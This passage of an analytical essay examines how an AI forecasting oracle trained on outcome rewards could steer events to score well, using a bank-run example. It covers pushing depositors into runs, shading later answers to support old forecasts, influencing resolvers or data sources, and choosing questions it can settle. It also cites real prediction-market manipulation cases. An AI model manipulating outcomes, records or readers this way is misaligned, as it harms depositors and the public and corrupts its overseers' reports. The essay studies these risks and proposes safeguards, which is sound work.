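Lenders may charge the bank more, which reduces its profits, and depositors who never saw the forecast may leave once they notice the withdrawals. Suppose, for illustration, that the first round of reactions gives s = 0.1 and that each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. After two rounds s is 0.18, after five it is about 0.34, and it eventually approaches 0.5. For a bank whose accurate forecast is 10%, the best-scoring answer is 0% once s passes one sixth, which in this example happens in the second round.

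The wording of the question matters too. "Will the bank fail before the end of 2031?" counts a failure at any point before then, so if a run causes the bank to fail in 2026, the answer stays yes. If the question is instead about the bank's share price on the last day of 2031, the price has five years to recover from a scare in 2026.

A longer wait sometimes adds little or nothing to a forecast's influence, even when readers can affect the result. A run can empty a bank within days, so s may be almost as large for a question that resolves next week as for one that resolves in 2031. If the forecast only hastens the collapse of a bank that was going to fail by 2031 anyway, its influence is larger on a one-year question than on a five-year one, which would have resolved "yes" regardless. New forecasts may also displace old ones, since a depositor in 2029 will care more about the latest answer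 than about one from 2026.

The sign of an answer's influence can depend on the time horizon. An alarming answer might make a bank more likely to fail in the first few weeks, because depositors move faster than officials, but less likely to fail over five years, if it leads the regulator to demand more capital. A five-year question gives the oracle more opportunity to affect the result, but one would need to know the particular bank and the answer's readers to determine the size or sign of s.

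### A learner that chases the score and a learner that corrects its error

Whether an oracle exploits its influence depends on how the trainers use the result. Suppose it publishes p and the outcome is y.

One kind of learner treats y as the right answer and moves p a small step towards it. The average step is proportional to

q(p) − p,

which is zero only when the forecast equals the actual chance of failure. This learner can come to rest only at a fixed point. In training, it corresponds to computing the gradient of the Brier loss with the observed result held constant, as in ordinary supervised learning.

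The other kind of learner tries out answers and repeats those that score well. On average it moves in the direction

(q(p) − p) + s(p − ½).

The extra term is the reward for changing the bank's chances. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the extra term still pushes the answer away from 50% if s is positive. For the bank with c = 0.06 and s = 0.4, the error-correcting learner stops at 10%, while the score-chasing learner continues to 0%.

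Perdomo and colleagues have names for the two destinations. A *performatively optimal* forecast has the lowest expected loss when each candidate forecast faces the outcomes that it would itself bring about. A *performatively stable* forecast has the lowest expected loss when every candidate faces the same outcomes, namely those that followed from publishing the stable forecast. In symbols, with L(p, q) for the expected loss of answer p when the chance of failure is q:

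- p is performatively optimal if it minimises L(p, q(p));
- p* is performatively stable if p = p* minimises L(p, q(p*)).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close when influence is weak. For the Brier loss on a yes/no question, their bound on the distance between them is s, which is reassuring when s = 0.05 but nearly useless when s = 0.85.

Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply this distinction to oracles. A stop-gradient makes machine-learning software treat a quantity, here the world's response to the answer, as constant when calculating how to change the weights. They prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They also prove that small correction steps settle at a nearby fixed point if the actual chance there rises by less than one point for each point added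 to the forecast. For the bank, this condition is s below 1.

Either learner may take a long time to reach its end point, or never reach it. Suppose the trainers start with a forecast of 10% for the bank with c = 0.1 and s = 0.85, and after each round of results they replace the forecast with the failure rate they observed. The forecasts run 10%, 18.5%, 25.7%, 31.9% and so on, with the gap to 67% shrinking by 15% each round. After ten rounds the forecast would be about 56%. If each round took five years, getting that far would take 50 years.

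A learner that started at 10% and took small steps to improve its score would move down to 0%. The expected loss rises until the answer reaches about 46% and then falls, so this learner would never reach 100%, which scores even better. A model that tried widely different answers might find the better answer, and so might a model that could work out how depositors would react.

Most of the forecasting systems described so far would behave like the score-chasing learner if their operators published the answers. They use policy gradients, which Treutlein and Hudson note lead towards the performative optimum. Learning to estimate each answer's score and then choosing the answer with the highest estimate also leads there. The alternative is fairly easy to apply to a model that outputs only a number. But a language model that reasons in words before it answers makes a long series of separate choices,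 and ordinary gradients can't pass through them. This is one reason trainers use policy gradients.

The trainers could avoid this by drawing two answers independently from the model, publishing the first, and using only the second in the update, scored against what happened to the bank. Treutlein and Hudson connect this approach to an earlier training method called decoupled approval. Depositors never see the second answer, so its score can't benefit from any influence on them, and on average the update points towards a fixed point even though the model is a language model trained by reward. The drawback is that the published answer affects the update only through its effect on the result.

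Holding the result fixed doesn't guarantee a well-behaved oracle. If a company kept whichever training method had the lowest loss on live questions, it would bring back the incentive to influence results, much as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did. Even without that incentive, the model could still have learned some other goal.

An accurate answer can still do harm. The error-correcting learner ends up telling depositors that the fragile bank has a 67% chance of failing. That forecast is accurate, but if the learner had announced 0%, the bank's chance of failing would have been 10%.

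There may also be more than one accurate answer. In a bank-run example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), depositors' response to a prediction has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of the three would be accurate. An error-correcting learner would end at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. The bank's prospects would then depend on the model's first guess. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to an oracle that picks whichever fixed point gives it the best score, because nothing is optimising the choice. They think the safest oracle would predict only things it cannot influence.

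### Are predictable worlds bad ones?

An oracle that scores better by making events more predictable might do worse harm than spoiling a few forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, and notes that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein suggest that the most predictable worlds may be ones where everybody is dead or a hostile superintelligence is in control.

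The bank example supports a weaker claim, that an oracle maximising its score will favour whichever kind of certainty it can reach most easily. The uncertainty term q(1 − q) is as small when the chance of failure is 5% as when it is 95%, so the Brier loss does not itself favour disaster. In the case with s = 0.4, the more predictable future is the one in which the bank survives, so such an oracle makes survival more likely. There is some reason to think that the easier certainty will often be the bad kind, because a closed bank stays closed, while a healthy one has to go on surviving until the deadline. But that depends on the question and would need to be argued case by case.

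A common reply is that people won't act out a prediction they dislike. If the oracle predicts that its readers will do something and regret it, they can simply not do it, and the prediction fails. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that fixed points will probably look good to the oracle's readers. They add that an answer only needs to look good enough for people to go along with it, so the oracle has little reason to make the future worse in order to make it look as attractive as possible.

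They also recognise exceptions where people don't realise that their own actions will cause the bad outcome, or where it is in each person's interest to act anyway.

A bank run fits the second exception. Suppose a depositor would lose a tenth of her savings if the bank failed. After the oracle announces certain failure and the real chance rises to 95%, she would lose 9.5% of her savings on average by leaving the money where it is, while moving it takes an afternoon. She may badly want the bank to survive and understand that withdrawals will make it fail. But her own deposit is too small to save it, so she withdraws, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about shareholders, who would all prefer the price to rise but do better individually by selling once they hear that it will fall.

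The reply works much better when the reader controls the outcome. If the oracle tells the bank's directors that a planned merger will ruin the bank, they can cancel the merger. If it sends its forecast only to the regulator, a high number may bring help, in which case s is negative. Whether people make an unwelcome prediction about the bank come true therefore depends largely on who reads it. In the running example, the operators chose to publish it to depositors.

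Hubinger and colleagues also object that an oracle limited to futures people will accept has an incentive to look for predictable futures that merely seem good. People are poor judges of complicated situations many years away. The reply also doesn't protect against false answers that people are glad to hear, as the bank with s = 0.4 shows. Everybody likes to hear that the chance of failure is 0%, so nobody resists the prediction, and the bank does become safer. Yet about one in seventeen banks that the oracle declares perfectly safe will fail, and some depositors will have left their savings there because of the prediction.

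A world emptied of people is a far more extreme outcome than a bank run. The reward for the bank question depends only on what happens to the bank, so if a run is enough to earn it, the oracle has no reason to cause a wider catastrophe. The extreme outcome would require an oracle whose answers could affect far more than one bank, and which could find the answers that did so. Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that predictive models will generally maximise their accuracy, but they think it is plausible and would be dangerous.

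Both groups are also thinking mainly of models trained on historical data. Such training doesn't determine how a model will use its influence once people start reading its answers. Hudson and Treutlein see this as some reason for hope. Suppose that announcing 80% would make an event 80% likely, and announcing 30% would make it 30% likely. An oracle that maximises its expected score would choose 80%, because its expected Brier loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that just reports its honest estimate would not favour either answer. The two oracles score equally well on historical data, and honest reporting is simpler because it doesn't require working out which answer would score best, so training might well produce the honest kind.

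Rewarding published answers on outcomes breaks that tie. For the bank with s = 0.85, honest reporting has an expected loss of 0.22 and announcing certain failure has an expected loss of 0.05, so honest reporting, though simpler, now scores far worse.

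## How unresolved questions give an AI a stake in the way they are settled

So far, the oracle has influenced the bank through a single answer, by publishing a number that depositors react to. But the question stays open for five years, and in that time the oracle may answer thousands of others, some about the same bank, its lenders or its regulator. Those later answers could also affect whether the bank fails, long after the oracle has answered 10%.

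### Foresight and hindsight

Hudson and Treutlein distinguish between an oracle that tries to maximise its expected accuracy at the moment it answers and one that tries to maximise its accuracy in hindsight, once the question has resolved. The first may pick an answer that tends to come true, but it has no further stake in what happens to the bank once it has answered. The second can still gain in 2029 if a new answer can push events towards what it said in 2026.

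By then the old answer p is fixed, and only the chance of failure q can change. The expected Brier loss is

p² + (1 − 2p)q.

If the oracle said 10%, each percentage point taken off the bank's chance of failing lowers the oracle's expected loss by 0.008. If it said 90%, each point added lowers the loss by the same amount. An answer of 50% gives it no stake. The original answer determines which outcome the oracle benefits from, even if circumstances have changed, so an oracle that said 90% about a bank that has since recovered would gain from a new crisis.

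The two aims score equally well on historical data, where no later answer can affect an outcome. Hudson and Treutlein think the first is obviously safer, but they are less clear about how to select for it. Scoring each published answer separately helps a little, because the 2029 answer then gets no credit for improving the 2026 answer's score and loses points for any accuracy it gives up. But a model could still learn the broader aim of having all its answers come true.

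Even an oracle that cares only about its present answer could end up supporting its earlier ones. If it reasons that its later answers will follow the same policy as this one, it may adopt a policy of supporting earlier forecasts because it expects those later answers to support this one. Hudson and Treutlein think this is especially likely if the oracle expects more questions before the present one resolves. An oracle answering a five-year question would almost certainly expect more.

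### How the backlog builds up

Suppose the operators ask 1,000 five-year questions a year. After five years, old questions close about as fast as new ones open, and about 5,000 are open at any time. If a tenth of the banks fail, on average halfway through the five years, those questions resolve early and the number open is about 4,750.

One new answer can affect many of these questions. Suppose someone asks the oracle in 2029 how likely a banking panic is, and it gives a figure ten percentage points below its honest estimate. This raises its expected Brier loss on the new question by 0.01. But suppose the reassuring answer also lowers the chance of failure by half a percentage point in each of five open questions about banks, all of which the oracle answered with 10%. Its expected loss on those questions then falls by 5 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.02, twice the increase on the new question.

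Smaller distortions have an even better ratio of gain to penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it. Shading the answer by one percentage point adds a penalty of 0.0001 and, in this example, gains 0.002. An oracle that aimed to maximize its total score would therefore nearly always shade its answers a little.

An AI is unlikely to learn this by trial and error. If trainers rewarded each answer with the combined score of 5,000 independent questions, the noise would be far larger than the net gain of 0.01. By the rough test used earlier, a learner would need about 23 million answers of each kind to detect that gain. The backlog is mainly a concern with a model that already aims for a good total score and can work out how its answers affect one another.

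### Paying the oracle by the period

Trainers might hope to shorten the horizon by rewarding the oracle each month for the state of its forecasts. The incentive this creates depends on which forecasts they count.

Scoring an open question requires a provisional result, such as a market's current estimate of the chance that a bank will fail. An alarming answer from the AI today could raise that estimate and improve the score of an old, pessimistic forecast by this evening, even if the bank never fails. Hudson and Treutlein point out that this influence is immediate, so shortening the time horizon doesn't remove it.

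If the trainers count only resolved questions, the oracle gains by influencing which questions resolve during the period and how they resolve. A short enough period might leave no time for this. But the oracle would then have an incentive to be accurate only on forecasts that resolve within the period, which rules out a direct forecast for 2031. Hudson and Treutlein are not optimistic that this approach would produce safe predictions.

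A backlog makes it even less promising, because old questions come due in every period. If all the questions in the example have year-end deadlines, about 900 of them resolve on the night of December 31. An answer published that week could affect any that were still in doubt.

Rewarding the oracle by the period also gives it a stake in when questions are resolved, as discounting does. It gains from early bank failures if each resolved question earns a reward, and from delay if each one brings a penalty.

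### Changing the record instead of the event

It may be easier to change the recorded answer to a question about a bank than to change what happens to the bank. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018) describes how one betting platform settles a question. Whoever creates the question chooses an end time, a source of information and a person to report the outcome. Other users can then dispute the report, or declare the question invalid if its wording is ambiguous.

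The table applies these steps to the bank.

| What can vary | How it could change the bank's result | What would give the oracle access |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A rival buys the collapsing bank, and the question doesn't say whether this counts as failure | Operators ask the oracle to draft questions or clarify old ones |
| Data source | The regulator's list leaves the bank out by mistake | The people who compile the list rely on the oracle's answers |
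| Resolver's judgement | Two reports conflict, and the resolver believes the wrong one | The resolver reads the oracle's answers, or articles that quote them |
| Date | The regulator closes the bank on 2 January 2032 instead of 30 December 2031 | Officials ask the oracle when a closure would do least damage |
| Voiding | The bank merges, and the resolver drops the question as unanswerable | Operators ask the oracle which old questions are still fair |

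An oracle that only forecasts has little access to any of these. It gains access when people start using it to run the process. They would be tempted to do this, since a system that can forecast bank failures can probably also write questions and read regulatory filings. By 2031 the operators might use a later version of the oracle as the resolver.

Voiding a question matters most when the score is a penalty. If an oracle gives a bank a 10% chance of failing and the bank then fails, the oracle's Brier loss is 0.81, or zero if the resolver drops the question. Voiding can also bias training unintentionally, even if resolvers drop only questions without a usable result, as Han and colleagues' system does. Suppose resolvers drop half of all bank failures because the endings are messy, but keep every survival. Of 100 banks that each have a 10% chance of failing, they would record on average five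 failures and 90 survivals, so the oracle would learn to answer 5.3%.

### What bettors have done

The forecasting systems described so far haven't had a backlog of published long-range answers. But people who bet on prediction markets hold open positions on questions that somebody else will settle, and some appear to have interfered with the result.

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the late traders were not acting on real news.

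Dai and colleagues examined the tenth of windows with the most lopsided late trading. When that trading went against a side whose market prices implied at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. The researchers used profits to identify 821 likely manipulators, about one in 300 of the accounts that traded the contract, who took $8.2 million in those windows. They did not observe anyone's intentions.

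In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and the late surge largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the same test had made $7.4 million in the suspect windows. In the next 79 days, they made $8,000. Their profits were likely to fall anyway, because the researchers had selected the accounts for winning, but that doesn't explain why the trading pattern also changed.

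A fifteen-minute version of the contract showed a late rise of only about 7%, because the bettors were relying on a push in the last few seconds, and over a longer window the price has usually moved too far for a small push to matter. A longer wait can therefore leave less room for influence when the question is about a price at a particular moment. This doesn't apply to the bank question, which a run on the bank in any year can settle.

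Other bettors seem to have tampered with the measuring instrument. Polymarket settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. According to *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026), the reading jumped 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026 and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures. One user had bet on more than 21°C when most people expected 18°C, and made almost €30,000. The reading spiked again on 19 April according to Mealha, or 15 April according to DL News.

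Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the national weather service complained to the police about tampering after its technicians inspected the station. Rumours that somebody had used a hair dryer remained unverified. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport but let the payouts stand. Temperature was the earlier example of something an oracle couldn't influence, but a thermometer reading is far easier to change than the weather itself.

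In a third case, Polymarket used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that a false Russian advance appeared on the map as the bet resolved, then vanished. According to Responsible Statecraft, Polymarket had already paid the winners.

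In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War confirmed an unauthorised edit and apologised, but it did not say who made the edit or why, or mention betting. It said the edit happened on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, whereas 404 Media reported that the false advance was on the map before 10:48 UTC on the 15th. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the editor had money on the result. The institute now marks its map while staff are editing it and adds a notice when the day's changes are final.

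American regulators have also paid more attention to how bets settle. In March 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued advice asking exchanges to name the data source for each contract and assess how well that source would resist manipulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The CFTC also warned about contracts that depend on the action of one person or a small group.

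In June the CFTC proposed a wider rule. Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook* lists the integrity of settlement among the factors the CFTC would consider in judging a contract. PTG (2026), a trading industry group, agreed that the regulator should not approve contracts on whether a particular person will say a particular word. The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). A separate rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

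These cases are limited evidence about AI. They suggest that when money depends on a particular reading, a few people will look for ways to change it. But those people already wanted the money, and it is uncertain whether training would give an oracle a comparable goal. They could also choose bets they knew how to rig, and could trade or visit a weather station, whereas an oracle has to answer the questions it receives and can act only through the people who read its answers.

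The oracle has the advantage in other ways, since few bettors have thousands of positions open at once and even fewer have a large public that trusts their forecasts. It is also hard to say how common manipulation is, because any undetected cases go uncounted.

### How reliable are AI resolvers?

A service with thousands of open questions would probably want an AI to resolve them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions that the exchange Kalshi had already settled. Three language models received the same web sources for each question, up to ten in all, and each answered yes or no. The best single model agreed with Kalshi 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence agreed 83.4% of the time.

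Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time. But when the DeepSeek model was wrong, Meta's Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time.

A version in which the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers scored only 76.1%. Kota blames confident models for talking others out of correct answers, but the counts don't really support this. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, making 45 of them wrong and 43 right. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the discussion began.

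Accuracy also varied by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of 30 questions about finance but only 58% of 50 about companies, and a bank failure could fall into either category. Kota describes an earlier system from the data company Chainlink that was right 89.3% of the time overall and did best on sport, at 99.7%.

An error rate of 17% would badly distort training. Suppose a resolver records 17% of failures as survivals and 17% of survivals as failures. A bank with a 10% chance of failing would then have a 23.6% chance of a recorded failure (0.1 × 0.83 + 0.9 × 0.17). A proper scoring rule would reward forecasts of what the resolver records, so the oracle would learn to answer 23.6% instead of 10%.

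Real errors may also be biased in one direction. On one question about the S&P 500 share index, the models had only old forecasts to read. All three concluded that the index hadn't passed the threshold because they found no report that it had, and they were wrong. A resolver that reasons this way might miss the failure of an obscure bank, which would help an oracle that had given the bank a low chance of failing.

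Kota's most useful result is that the models' disagreements show which questions need a person. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. At that accuracy, the best answer for the 10% bank would be about 11.7%. If 1,000 questions resolved each year, people would have to settle the rest, about ten a week, which seems manageable.

### Which protections would work in training?

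Markets have long tried to separate the people who measure a result from those who profit from it. In its June proposal, the CFTC (2026) described the bets on cinema ticket sales it approved in 2010. An independent company would collect the figures, and studio employees who helped compile them could not trade. The equivalent for an oracle is a resolver that isn't rewarded for the oracle's success and doesn't depend on the oracle for information. Kota's results suggest that using a different model as the resolver isn't enough. If the two models share blind spots, the oracle may be able to predict the resolver's mistakes and be rewarded for doing so.

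Trainers can also name the data source before the oracle answers, which leaves less to argue about in 2031. Relying on one source is risky, as the Paris sensor showed, and a source may close or change its methods within five years. It would be safer to name several sources, with a rule for when they disagree, and to use only records their publishers have marked as final. Waiting an extra month for corrections would add less than 2% to a five-year delay.

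At first, the operators can easily hide the oracle's answers from the resolver by leaving them out of its instructions. But after five years, news articles may quote them. The operators would then have to remove forecasts from what the resolver reads, or restrict it to primary records such as the regulator's closure notices. By contrast, Kota describes an existing bot from the company UMA that checks its conclusions against live Polymarket prices. This may catch blunders, but if an oracle's forecast had moved the price, the bot would be treating the forecast as evidence of its own correctness. The bot's option to answer "Too Early" when the evidence is thin is worth copying.

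Identity checks and police complaints deter people who fear losing money or going to prison. These deterrents have no obvious equivalent for a model, and trainers can withhold reward for manipulation only if they detect it. But operators have one advantage over exchanges, because they know every forecast the oracle has outstanding. They could send new questions about the same bank to a different model whose reward doesn't depend on earlier forecasts.

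All of this protects only the record. Even a perfect resolver would have to record a failure that the oracle's own answers had caused.

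## How the reward can favour questions the answer can sway

In the bank example, the operators write the question and the oracle has to answer it, so no reward could lead the oracle to choose one question over another. Real requests often give an AI more choice about which question to answer.

If a customer asks which of fifty banks is most likely to fail before the end of 2031, and how likely that is, the oracle picks the event as well as the probability. If another customer asks whether her bank is in trouble, someone must make the question precise before the answer can be scored. An oracle that does this itself could forecast whether the bank will fail by 2031, or whether depositors will withdraw unusually large sums next month. An oracle that may reply "I don't know" chooses which questions count towards its record. Even an oracle that must answer every question exactly as worded can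 affect what people ask next, since an alarming answer about one bank will prompt questions about others.

### Easy questions and questions the oracle can settle

An honest forecast of an event that has a 60% chance of happening, and that no forecast can influence, has an expected Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An accurate forecast for the fragile bank described earlier has about the same expected loss, 0.22, so an honest oracle would gain little by choosing one question over the other. But announcing that the bank is certain to fail makes failure 95% likely and cuts the expected loss to 0.05, so an oracle that uses its influence can expect about a fifth of the loss if it chooses the bank question.

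The oracle would do better still with a question whose answer is already nearly certain. An honest forecast of a 1% event has an expected loss of about 0.01. The reward favours certainty, which the oracle can get by choosing such questions as well as by influencing outcomes. An oracle that picks trivial questions is harmless but useless, and the operators would soon notice. They would probably start accepting only questions that were still open, such as those to which a betting market gave a chance between 20% and 80%. Honest forecasts on those questions have expected losses between 0.16 and 0.25, so the oracle would score best on the ones it could settle itself.

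*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to which question a model was answering and only 0.5% to which model it was. The second figure is uncertain because the comparison covered only seven models, but the results suggest that a model could gain far more by choosing its questions well than by forecasting slightly better.

Averaging also makes some improvements count for more than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly, but does no better than chance on the coin flips, has an average loss of about 0.125. One who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but cuts the loss on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and looks better. The example assumes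 that the improvement comes from skill. A forecaster who achieved it by influencing the outcomes would get the same credit, and would have the most to gain on evenly balanced questions.

### Rewarding the oracle for naming the likeliest result

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a reward for questions in which the oracle chooses what to forecast. The oracle names the value it thinks most likely and states a probability, o. With F equal to 1 if the named value turns out to be right and 0 if not, the reward is

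g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

where g is an increasing, convex function and g′ is its slope. For any named value, the oracle does best by stating the true probability, P, and its expected reward is then g(P). Because g is increasing, it also does best by naming the likeliest value. If g(o) = o², the reward comes to one point when the named value is right, minus the Brier loss.

Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of still being independent at the end of 2031, a 30% chance of having merged and a 10% chance of having failed. Naming "independent" earns 0.36 on average, against 0.09 for "merged" and 0.01 for "failed", so the reward works as intended. But the reward is also higher for predictable targets. If a question's most likely outcome had a 95% chance, the oracle would earn 0.90 on average by naming it.

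Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this reward for answers that nobody reads before the question resolves. If depositors do read the answer, and naming "failed" makes failure 95% likely, then "failed" earns about 0.90 instead of 0.01. They think the worst questions to ask when people will see the answer are ones like this, where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely just by naming it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the oracle names the company on a list whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward runs from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst. An oracle could exploit this by naming a small company whose share price would jump when readers bought in. Armstrong and O'Rourke would accept some influence as long as the question is "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would have been best if the oracle had said nothing is still the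 best one overall. The question might meet this condition if one company were already far ahead of the others. But operators usually can't check, because they don't see what would have happened if the oracle had stayed silent.

### Skipping questions

An oracle rewarded for a low average loss should skip any question that it expects to raise that average. If its average is 0.15, it should skip every question whose probability is between about 18% and 82%, unless it can influence the result. As *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out, a forecaster may do better by skipping a question even if they know the exact probability.

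In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, more than 4,300 people could choose which events to forecast and aimed for a low average Brier score. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used data from the tournament in *An IRT forecasting model*. Almost 66% of the possible combinations of forecaster and event had no forecast. Bo and colleagues think it safe to assume that people chose strategically, favouring subjects they knew and events that looked easy. They didn't measure how many of the missing forecasts this explains, and people also skip questions because they are busy.

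Forecasters who don't care about points awarded years from now also have a reason to seek out questions that can resolve early in their favour. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes a leading forecaster's comment on whether the American government would sue certain technology companies. The forecaster wrote that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, whereas a "no" would probably come only after five years, when the points would no longer matter to them.

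Language models also abstain in some settings. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a simulated market whose traders were copies of GPT-5.2. In pilot runs, copies told to be cautious mostly put their money elsewhere, and the experimenter dropped them from the study. This shows how abstention can change whose forecasts get counted, but it isn't evidence that the copies were protecting a score, because they were following instructions.

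### Wanting more questions or fewer

An oracle that optimises its total score over all questions also has an incentive to influence what it is asked in future, and how often. Hudson and Treutlein compare an oracle that maximises its total accuracy with one that minimises its total inaccuracy. The first would do best with a fast stream of easy questions, while the second would do best if people stopped asking.

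The table shows what one more question is worth under several scoring methods. The easy question is about an event with a 1% chance of happening. The bank question is about the fragile bank, after the oracle has announced that the bank will certainly fail.

| What the oracle tries to improve | Easy question | 60% event | Fragile bank | Effect on what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of (1 − loss) | +0.99 | +0.76 | +0.95 | As many questions as possible |
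| Minus the total loss | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 | No more questions |
| Average loss, currently 0.15 | Improves it | Worsens it | Improves it | An easier mix |
| Total of (0.25 − loss) | +0.24 | +0.01 | +0.20 | More questions, mainly ones it can make certain |

For an oracle that maximises its total score across questions, adding a constant to the score for each answer determines whether more questions raise or lower that total. Trainers might overlook this effect because the constant doesn't change the best answer to any single question.

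As with the backlog of open questions, such an oracle could gain by giving up a little accuracy. Misstating a probability by ten percentage points raises its expected loss by only 0.01. If the error worries a customer into asking one more question, an oracle that maximises the total of (1 − loss) gains at least 0.75. If the error discourages a customer from asking about an event with a 60% probability, an oracle that minimises its total loss avoids an expected loss of 0.24.

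Training that scores each answer separately doesn't reward this behaviour. Hudson and Treutlein thought it plausible that such training would produce an oracle that considers only its score on the current answer, but they knew of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

### Learners that made their own task easier

In 2020, before today's language models, Krueger and colleagues studied learners that could change their own future inputs. In one test, besides the cooperation game described earlier, a learner predicted two random numbers each round. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. The learner could therefore accept a larger error in one round to make the first number easier to predict in the next.

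Learners trained by ordinary gradient training almost never learned to do this, because the training adjusted them only for the current round's error. Learners under population-based training, the outer loop described earlier that periodically copies the best learners over the worst, often did. A learner that distorted its earlier predictions faced an easier task at the comparison, so it scored well and the method copied it. This failure was more common with larger populations and shorter gaps between comparisons.

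Some learners failed even when the method compared them after every round, which seems too soon for an investment to bring any benefit. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. In the cooperation game, a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it is already receiving the benefit, and cooperation looks better than it is. The same correlation explains the failures of Q-learning, in which 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time when started from specially chosen conditions. Without those conditions, the agents always defected.

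The third environment, a simulated news site, was closer to an oracle that influences which questions people ask. A recommender had to predict which article each visitor would click on. Showing a visitor an article made visitors of that type more interested in its topic, and visitors who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender could therefore improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with a more predictable audience.

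The simulation included some drift in the audience by design. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made both the mix of visitors and their interests change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training changed the audience less than ordinary training did. This suggests that a weak learner may fail to find an incentive that a stronger one exploits.

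As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment. If a learner sacrifices some of its score to make the next round easier, a rival gets the benefit. Swapping worked well in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every round. On the simulated news site, it made no clear difference to how much the audience changed under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit that environment because the copies become different over time, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

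A forecasting company could try something similar by rotating several oracles among separate groups of customers. But context swapping assumes that the copies don't affect one another, and one oracle's answers could affect another's customers because they all read the same news and use the same banks. If the company kept whichever oracle had the best average score on the questions customers happened to ask, this outer loop could favour an oracle whose answers led customers to ask easy questions.

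### Later tests on language models

Krueger and colleagues' tests evaluate learning methods, so they don't apply directly to a finished language model. Hubinger and colleagues suggested testing a model through conversation. The tester would tell it that a bad answer now will do much more for its goals later, or for the different goals of a future version of it, and see whether it gives the bad answer. The result would be hard to interpret because the model might only be imitating a far-sighted character.

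Murphy and a co-author tested whether fine-tuned language models look ahead, and knew of no earlier public test. They expected the models to look ahead because fine-tuning trains them on whole passages instead of one word at a time. But planning a passage is very different from influencing what people will ask next month.

*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests a skill that would help with the latter. A model describes two words for a later copy of itself, which has no memory of the conversation and must work out which word was the target. In one version, the model must mislead the copy. Because the instructions supply the goal, the game can show whether a model can influence its later self, but not whether outcome rewards would lead it to try. None of these tests rewards a language model for real forecasts while letting its answers affect later questions, so the 2020 simulations are still the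 closest evidence.

### Taking away the choice

The simplest remedy is to have someone else choose the questions. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting models, takes its questions from prediction markets and databases such as Yahoo! Finance, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Trainers could also have a separate model write the questions, using a system like the one in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026).

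A fixed list stops the oracle from picking events or rewording requests, but the oracle may still affect what goes on the next list. Prediction markets add questions about whatever is in the news, and an oracle's warning about a bank may well be reported there. Trainers could avoid this by drawing banks at random from the regulator's full register.

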